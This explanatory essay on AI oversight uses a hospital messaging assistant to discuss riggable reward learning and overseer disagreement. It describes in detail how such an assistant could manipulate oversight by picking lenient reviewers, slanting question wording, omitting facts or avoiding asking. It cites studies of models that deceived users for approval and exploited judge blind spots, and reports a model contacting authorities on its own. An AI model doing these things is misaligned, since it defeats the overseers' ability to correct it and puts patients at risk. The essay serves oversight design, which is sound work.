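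To estimate these accuracies, the hospital needs test messages with known answers. For a disputed kind of harm, someone must already have decided which side is right. A nurse who puts more weight on a family's need to know may then score badly because she disagrees with that decision, and the assistant will stop consulting her. Gruber and colleagues mention a different approach, which selects people whose answers together reflect the range of views in the population.

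*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes how Google trained language models by asking experts to label only the most confusing examples. A language model first labels a large collection of examples. Software then groups similar examples, finds where the positive and negative labels overlap, and sends those cases to experts. Engineers retrain the model on the experts' labels and repeat the process, checking how closely the model agrees with the experts. The paper reports that this method used up to 10,000 times less training data with the same or better performance.

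The check uses *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each call 90% of messages harmless, they would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44. For this method to work well, experts would need to agree on the confusing cases, because otherwise the model's target depends on who labels the batch.

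### Second opinions and "I don't know"

Two overseers who are each right 80% of the time can make a question worthwhile when one can't. If the assistant sends case A only when both say "no harm", asking them is worth

0.7 × 0.64 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.04 × 20 = 0.66

which is about the same as asking one overseer who is right 90% of the time. Letting a third person break ties would lower this slightly, to 0.63, because a vote of two to one is no stronger as evidence than a single answer.

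Asking two overseers about the same message works only if they don't share the same mistakes, as with a committee of models. Asking one overseer again on another day can catch a careless mistake but not a lasting misunderstanding, and it delays the message. Either way, the hospital uses two queries on one message and has fewer left for others.

Letting an overseer answer "I don't know" can be an easier way to make her answers useful. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on two thirds of the messages and guesses on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If she has to say "harm" or "no harm", asking her about case A is worth nothing. If she instead says "I don't know" whenever she would have guessed, and the assistant then holds the message back, her remaining answers are 95% accurate and asking her is worth two thirds of 1.03, or 0.69. This works only if she can tell when she is guessing,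 and a busy overseer may also use the option to avoid difficult messages.

### Agreeing on a rule

Overseers who disagree could meet and agree on a written rule, but this takes staff away from other work, and agreement on the wording may not settle the cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) observes that legislators sometimes find it easier to pass an ambiguous law because each can read a preferred meaning into it. It also cites a public exercise by Anthropic in which about 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on how an AI system should behave. Some of the statements contradicted one another, and the organizers' filtering didn't remove every conflict.

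He and colleagues tested how much judges disagree when they apply the same written rules. They adapted 56 principles from a constitution that Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and had five openly available language models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations, and for two principles this happened in more than 85%. He and colleagues point out that a model told to "minimize harm" could count only physical harm or include emotional and reputational harm as well. The hospital's three readings differ in a similar way.

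One dissenting model was enough to count as disagreement, so the rules look more divisive in these figures than they would under a majority vote. All the judges were language models, and people might find different rules unclear.

Reading a principle broadly can change what a model does. Anthropic has reported that one of its Claude Opus models might try to contact the authorities about a user's egregiously immoral behaviour. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, by Nadeem, He and colleagues, gives the example of emailing a regulator about faked clinical trial results. They suggest that the model's behaviour may come from a principle favouring responses less risky for humanity in the long run, though they haven't shown that it does.

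He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell the judges how to read a rule, using 12 strategies based on legal practice, such as keeping strictly to the words or following the rule's purpose. They tested this on the five rules the judges disagreed on most. The judges usually disagreed most, or nearly so, without this guidance, but which strategies helped varied by rule.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. To find wordings that brought the verdicts closer together, He and colleagues had a language model propose new ones and a judge model apply each under all 12 strategies. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut the average entropy of the verdicts from 0.413 to 0.033. For a rule about respecting privacy, reputation and property, the average entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096 when the new wording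 only prohibited infringing them.

The new privacy rule might not suit the hospital. A duty to respect the father's privacy could require the assistant to find out whether he had given permission, while a ban on infringing it might not. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions that He and colleagues selected. But He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's writers intended. For example, the hospital could remove nearly all disagreement about case A by defining harm as bodily injury, and the assistant would then send the diagnosis every time.

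Courts also limit disagreement by following their earlier decisions, a practice called *stare decisis*. After a panel of overseers rules on case A, the assistant could store the facts, the verdict and the reason, and apply the ruling to similar messages without asking again. The reason helps it judge which messages are similar. If the panel objected because the father hadn't given permission, the ruling doesn't cover a patient who has given it.

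A bad ruling lasts until someone challenges it, and staff may also change their minds for good reasons. The hospital therefore needs a way to reopen old rulings and must decide who can overturn them. The record should include the vote because, if the panel split three to two, replacing one member could reverse the ruling.

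## How the agent can influence which questions are asked and how they are answered

Suppose a panel of five would rule by three votes to two that the disclosure in case A is harmful. An assistant that picks one member to ask can get either verdict if it knows who holds which view. Nobody on the panel has to make a mistake for this to happen, and the assistant will be on record as having asked an authorised overseer and followed her answer.

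So far the assistant has asked questions only to find out what the staff mean by harm. Suppose the hospital also scores it on how many messages it sends. It then benefits whenever an overseer answers "no harm", even when she is wrong, and it makes at least six choices that can affect her answer.

| What the assistant chooses | How the choice could favour sending the diagnosis in case A |
|---|---|
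| Whether to ask | It treats the message as routine and asks nobody |
| Whom to ask | It asks a nurse who thinks families should know, not the privacy officer |
| Which case to ask about | It asks about a milder disclosure and applies the ruling to this one |
| When to ask | It asks at the end of a shift, after 50 routine questions |
| What words to use | It asks whether it may "let a worried daughter know how her father is" |
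| What background to give | It leaves out that the father hasn't given permission |

Somebody has to make each of these choices, so the hospital can only decide who makes them and what that person or system gains from the answer.

### Why an agent would look for easy answers

An agent can misuse these choices without being hostile to its overseers. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, argues that an agent whose goal involves its users has a reason to influence them, unless its designers specifically remove that reason. This includes a system that faithfully follows instructions, which will predict more success with easy instructions and so favour plans that lead people to give them. Detecting ambiguity well doesn't avoid the problem. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* points out that the system still has to resolve each ambiguity by asking a user, so all the usual worries about asking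 users apply.

In the hospital example, an assistant that wants to know whether a disclosure is harmful values questions differently from one that wants a particular answer. Suppose one nurse says "no harm" to every disclosure. Her answer carries no information, so an assistant that wants to know places zero value on asking her. But an assistant that the hospital scores by the verdicts it receives expects a score of 2 from asking her and sending the message. It expects only 1.4 from asking an overseer who is always right, because there is a 30% chance that the overseer will say "harm". If it asks the nurse and sends the message, the true average result is a loss of 4.6.

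### The child who asks one parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes when a learner can influence its own conclusion in this way. In one example, a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor asks one parent and takes the answer as final. It is easier to do well at banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

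A *reward function* is a rule that scores how well things went, and each career has its own. The child's learning process assigns a probability to each reward function *R* after a complete history *h* of actions and observations. Here, the reward function for the career the parent names gets a probability of 1.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent can shift the conclusion it expects to reach, on average, by acting differently. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so that a history can only be evidence about those facts. If μ stands for a possible state of the world, this means that

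*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ) *P*(μ | *h*), summed over all possible μ

The first factor in the sum links the reward function to the world, and nothing the agent does appears in it.

Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the child believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Riggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
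|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | Yes |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |

If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the family, and the child can discover it from either of them.

If the child knows that they differ, it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother and receives 10. The child learns nothing from her answer because it already knew what she would say, but asking her still determines its goal.

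When the parents' answers are independent, the child has no reason to prefer asking either one, but the process is still influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain of banking if it asked the mother and of medicine if it asked the father. Banking and medicine can't both be the right career in the same family, so no fact about the family determines the answer.

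A little knowledge is enough to make such a process riggable. If the child learns that its mother has a 60% chance of saying "banker" and its father still has a 50% chance, it expects a reward of 6.4 from asking her and 5.5 from asking him. A hospital assistant could easily have this kind of knowledge, because the records that help it find the most accurate overseers also show which ones say "no harm" most often.

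An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss that is bad by every standard it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. A child who knows that the parents differ still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 after asking her and only 1 after asking the father. In the hospital, the assistant might similarly delay a message until a lenient nurse comes on shift, even if the delay is bad for the patient on every reading it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, while any riggable process can lead to one if the rewards are suitably relabelled.

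### A test for honest inquiry

Someone who asks honestly can't expect the answer to move her opinion in a particular direction. If she expected that, she should already have changed her mind. The average of her possible conclusions, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal her current belief, whichever question she picks.

The hospital assistant passes this test if it interprets answers correctly. It starts with a weight of 0.3 on reading I, which defines harm as a setback to interests without consent. If it asks about case A, there is a 30% chance that the answer is "harm", which raises the weight to 1, and a 70% chance that it is "no harm", which lowers the weight to 0, so the average weight after the answer is still 0.3. If it asks about the bill in case C, each answer has a 50% chance. "Harm" raises the weight to 0.6 and "no harm" lowers it to 0, so the average is again 0.3.

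The averages match only if the assistant accounts for who is answering. A "no harm" from the nurse who always says it should not change the assistant's weights. If the assistant took her answer at face value, it would drop reading I, and that change would be predictable before it asked her.

The hospital could run a rough version of this test by randomly assigning similar messages to different overseers, times of day and wordings. If one nurse judges 10% of them harmful and the privacy officer judges 40% harmful, and the assistant treats their answers alike, then whoever chooses the overseer partly determines the verdict.

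### Playing chess to lose

A process can pass this test and still leave room for manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides its side and its goal. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it gets a reward if it loses.

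Whether or not the agent swaps, the chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward when its opponent wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps and then tries to lose.

The test misses this because it measures only how likely each goal is overall, and the swap changes which goal goes with which situation. The same could happen in the hospital. Suppose tomorrow's messages will be either all disclosures like case A or all bills like case C, with equal odds, and the assistant has to book a reviewer today. One reviewer objects only to disclosures and the other only to bills. Whichever it books, the chance of a "harm" verdict is one half. But sending a disclosure brings a benefit of 2 and sending a bill only 1, so the assistant books the reviewer who objects only to bills.

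Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The matching uninfluenceable process can be strange, though. For the child with independent parents, when both parents favour banking, the right goal would be one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. This produces the correct averages, but neither parent intended anything like it.

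### A robot that avoids the question

Armstrong and colleagues put the example on a grid of twelve squares to see what learners would do in practice. A robot starts between a pile of money and a stethoscope. Reaching the money is worth 10 if the right career is banking, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 if it is medicine. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. A standard robot gives each career a probability of one half until it asks a parent, and it adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches.

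They compared it with a robot whose goal is whatever the mother would say if it walked straight to her. They scored both robots against her answer, which they treated as correct.

| What the robot believes | What the standard robot does | Its true reward | What the other robot does | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
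| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| The parents agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard robot walks to the mother to ask her, even though it could already predict her answer, because the answer counts only once she has given it.

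The second row shows an incentive not to ask. The robot can predict that either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it with a goal worth at most 1. As long as it doesn't ask, it still gives banking a probability of one half, so it calculates that the money is worth half of 10, minus a penalty of 0.1 for one step, or 4.9, but its true reward is −0.1.

This incentive depends on what the agent may do without an answer. If the hospital holds back every ambiguous message until an overseer clears it, the assistant gains nothing by not asking. But the rule gives it a stronger reason to find a lenient overseer, since only a "no harm" answer releases the message. It also gives the assistant a reason to classify messages as unambiguous, because those don't need clearance.

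### Asking what someone would have said

The second robot uses a remedy that, according to Armstrong and colleagues, can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with an envelope. If people tell an agent to pursue the goal written in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change that goal. If they tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour, the agent can write its own. But they can also tell it to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but doing so doesn't change what the envelope would have contained otherwise.

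To apply this to a learner, the designers choose a default way of behaving, π, and define the right reward function by where π would have led:

*P*(*R* | μ) = Σ *P*(*h* | π, μ) *P*(*R* | *h*), summed over all complete histories *h*

The hospital could define harm in case A as whatever the privacy officer would have said was harmful if someone had sent her the full facts on an ordinary morning. The nurse's answer would then only be evidence of what the officer would say. If the nurse approves everything, her answer provides almost no evidence, so the assistant gains nothing by choosing to ask her.

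The remedy assumes that the assistant can estimate how a conversation that never took place would have gone. The result also depends on the default, so if the privacy officer misunderstands case A, even an assistant that does everything right will reproduce her misunderstanding. Designers must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, a problem that Armstrong and colleagues leave open.

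They also acknowledge that making a learning process uninfluenceable conflicts with human control. If people can modify the process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can influence those people. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. But the hospital needs to be able to reopen bad rulings, and it may not know in advance which ones will be bad.

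### What wording can do

*The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* imagines a system that doesn't know whether people want cake or death. People say "cake" if it asks a dull question, but it can get them to say "death" by asking a seductive one. If the system assumes that people are rational, it can still explain both answers by concluding that people value cake in worlds where they heard the dull question and death in worlds where they heard the seductive one. This explanation fits every observation, so the system can ask the seductive question and act on the reply.

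Designers might try to exclude this by counting the question as the system's own action and not as part of the world. But according to the essay, once the system has asked, the question is a vibration in the air, and people could have preferences about worlds that contain it. To avoid the mistake, the system has to know that people are irrational, recognize this as a case of that irrationality, and have sound principles for deciding how to ask.

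It can be hard to tell when the agent's wording has improperly influenced an answer, because some differences in wording should change the answer. For example, staff may approve "letting a worried daughter know how her father is" but reject "disclosing a diagnosis without permission". The first wording appeals to sympathy and also omits the lack of permission, and either difference could lead a sensible person to answer differently.

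Current systems are persuasive enough for this to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI systems changed people's views on policy more than any group of humans tested, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. An AI system also raised more than three times as much for charity as canvassers did. People were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

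Among people whom the researchers contacted again, the average change of opinion caused by AI fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading would help little in the hospital, where the assistant needs the overseer's agreement only long enough to send the message.

These systems had instructions to persuade, and the people were volunteers in online studies, so the results don't show how often an assistant would slant its questions or how much it would sway trained staff. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

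### Harm that nobody is asked about

An agent can also exploit its overseers without planning to. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns approval, so if a judge mistakenly approves a kind of bad output, the agent learns to produce more of it. The agent does not need a model of the judge or a wish to mislead anyone for this to happen.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that language models trained on approval from simulated users learned to deceive them or encourage harmful plans when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users would reward such behaviour, a model learned to recognize those users from context and behaved properly with everyone else. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change.

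The models' written reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so it can't show whether the models intended to manipulate anyone, though the outcome for an overseer is the same either way.

Using other models to filter the worst conversations out of the training data reduced the harm in some settings but not others. A ticket-booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began discouraging users from booking at all, which was harder to detect. Because the feedback came from simulated users and some settings were deliberately artificial, the study is better evidence that such behavior can occur than of how often it does.

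This outcome is especially a problem for a system that asks only when it is uncertain, because no question comes up if training moves its behaviour to where a judge is wrong but confident. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* with Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a reply is harmful. Jev can decide alone when it is at least 93% confident and send other replies to a stronger judge. Before any training, it confidently rated as harmless 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. It never confidently rated a harmless reply as harmful, so all its confident errors were of the kind that training could exploit.

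Lee, Moon and colleagues then trained two language models to earn Jev's approval. They measured how much harm Jev confidently passed and what share of all the remaining harm this made up. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful and Jev confidently passes 10 of them. If training reduces the harmful replies to 20 and the ones Jev confidently passes to 5, the amount halves from 1% of replies to 0.5%, while the share rises from 10% to 25%.

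This is roughly what happened when the reward was Jev's estimated probability that a reply was harmless. The amount fell in all 11 runs, though the drop was statistically clear in only seven. In the main run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful requests. The share rose in most runs because training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed.

The result changed when they turned the same judge's estimates into a simple pass or fail. Confidently passed harm rose in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. A standard safety benchmark still showed improvement, so a team that relied on it would have accepted the training. The effect of training therefore depends heavily on how designers turn a judge's verdict into a reward.

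These measurements came from another language model, which overstated the problem. When two people reviewed a sample of replies that Jev had confidently passed and this model had flagged, their final verdict was "harmful" for only 13.3%. However, the stronger judges that might have given a second opinion did little better than Jev. Across the whole review, people judged ten of the confidently passed replies harmful. The study's second judge model caught none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one. Committees of models share blind spots for similar reasons.

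The two reviewers often disagreed, and they never both called a reply harmful when Jev had confidently passed it. These replies seem to be borderline cases for people too. A system should bring such cases to an overseer, but because Jev was confident about them, no one would have been asked.

### Giving the choice to someone else

One remedy is to let a separate system that gains nothing from the assistant's success choose the question, the overseer, the time and the wording. Armstrong and colleagues' definitions show why this could work. Suppose a stranger flips a coin to decide which parent the child asks about a career. Even if the child knows the parents would answer differently, it has a 50% chance of each career whatever it does. The child can't control the coin, so the process is uninfluenceable from the child's point of view.

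The answer isn't necessarily right, since the child's career now depends on a coin. The hospital still has to decide whose verdict should count.

The separate system also needs a score, which can give it a stake of its own. If the hospital rewards it for predicting answers correctly, it may choose overseers who are easy to predict. If the hospital rewards it when staff say they understood a question, it may learn to make them feel they understand even when they don't. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists a version of this as an unsolved problem: how a system can explain things to its programmers without treating them as something to optimize.

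Even a neutral chooser depends on the assistant for information. The assistant drafts the messages and reports the facts, and it can still fail to mark a message as ambiguous. Separating the chooser from the assistant achieves little if both are copies of one model and the hospital trains them together to send more messages.

The hospital can at least hide the overseer's identity from the assistant. Williams and colleagues expect anonymous reviewers to be harder to exploit than users, because a model with no information about a reviewer can't target her particular weaknesses. It can still learn tactics that work on reviewers in general.

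### Fixing the wording

The hospital could put every question on a standard form that states who will receive the message, what it reveals and whether the patient has given permission. The assistant would fill in the facts but could not add an appeal to sympathy. The form would also be short, which Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest would help. When they limited an AI system to roughly human message length and writing speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. But those debaters still moved people by nearly 10 points, so limiting length doesn't make a slanted question harmless.

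A standard form has a slant too, because someone has to choose its words. But the assistant doesn't control that slant, and the hospital can test different versions of the form and change them.

Forms work poorly for new kinds of harm. If nobody thought to include a line for permission, the people who answer questions about case A won't know that the father hasn't given it. A box for "other relevant information" would solve this, but it would also let the assistant choose its words again. A member of staff could fill in the box instead, though each question would then take more staff time.

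### Auditing messages at random

Random audits are the only remedy here that can check cases the assistant never flagged. In a discussion on Arbital, one commenter proposed a system that usually predicts what a person would say and asks a real person only with a small probability. The commenter argued that this system would cause a catastrophe only if its predictions were wrong or if a version that always asked would also have caused one.

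Yudkowsky (2015) replied that this holds only if people would answer the same way without having seen the earlier questions. A reviewer who had read 99 disclosures to relatives might notice a pattern and object to the hundredth, even if a reviewer who saw only that one might approve it. Another comment in the discussion raises the possibility that the system will find a proposal that people would approve by mistake, in which case predicting their answer perfectly gives no protection.

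An audit needs a large sample to find rare harm. If 0.54% of unflagged messages are harmful, as in the main run with Jev, an audit of 100 messages has a 42% chance of including at least one harmful message. The hospital would need to audit about 550 messages for a 95% chance, or about 1,100 if reviewers recognize only half of the harmful messages they read. Harm aimed at a small group is also easy to miss. If the assistant mistreats only 2% of patients, a random sample of 100 patients has a 13% chance of including none of them.

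Audits can also deter an assistant that weighs consequences, if the penalty is high enough. Suppose it gains 2 from every harmful message that nobody checks, and the hospital audits 5% of messages. The penalty for a harmful message found in an audit must then exceed 38 for the assistant to lose, on average, by sending one. This assumes that the assistant can't tell which messages the hospital will audit and that reviewers recognize the harm. If reviewers miss it, the audit only adds another approval.

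For case A, the review has to happen before the message goes out, because an audit the next day could only prevent similar mistakes.

### Modelling what the overseer believed

An answer can be useful even if the overseer misunderstood the case, as long as the system correctly models what she believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and people approved. A system that treats this approval as a response to what the hand actually did learns to hold its hand in front of the ball, while one that correctly models what people believed they saw learns that they like grasping.

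Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a set of features, each present to some degree. The true value of the behaviour and the overseer's feedback then have the same form:

true value = Σ (how strongly each feature is present) × (how much she values it)

feedback = Σ (how strongly she believes it is present) × (how much she values it)

If the system knows the features and her beliefs about them, it can infer her values from her feedback. Suppose she values a disclosure to a relative at *r*₁ and the absence of permission at *r*₂. In case A, she assumes that the father has agreed, so her feedback depends only on *r*₁. If she gives the message a 0, *r*₁ is 0 and *r*₂ could still be anything. If she later learns that he hasn't agreed and gives it −20, *r*₁ + *r*₂ is −20, so *r*₂ is −20.

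More generally, Lang and Forré show that an overseer's feedback leaves ambiguity if two sets of values would produce the same feedback but rank actual behaviour differently. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across the cases she sees vary enough to cover every combination of features that can actually occur. If she always assumes that patients have given permission, no number of answers will reveal what she thinks of cases where they haven't.

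Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features she thinks in. They show that a less exact model can be enough if it is flexible enough to represent everything the true model could. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest building such models from large pretrained networks. Their work is theoretical.

A model of the overseer's beliefs is also risky if an assistant with a stake in the answer can use it. The assistant can predict what she will believe after reading a question and look for wording that gives her a convenient false belief. It can also dismiss answers it doesn't want, for example by attributing a "harm" verdict to a misunderstanding. The hospital would therefore have to keep the model away from the assistant and check any claims about what overseers believed by asking them.
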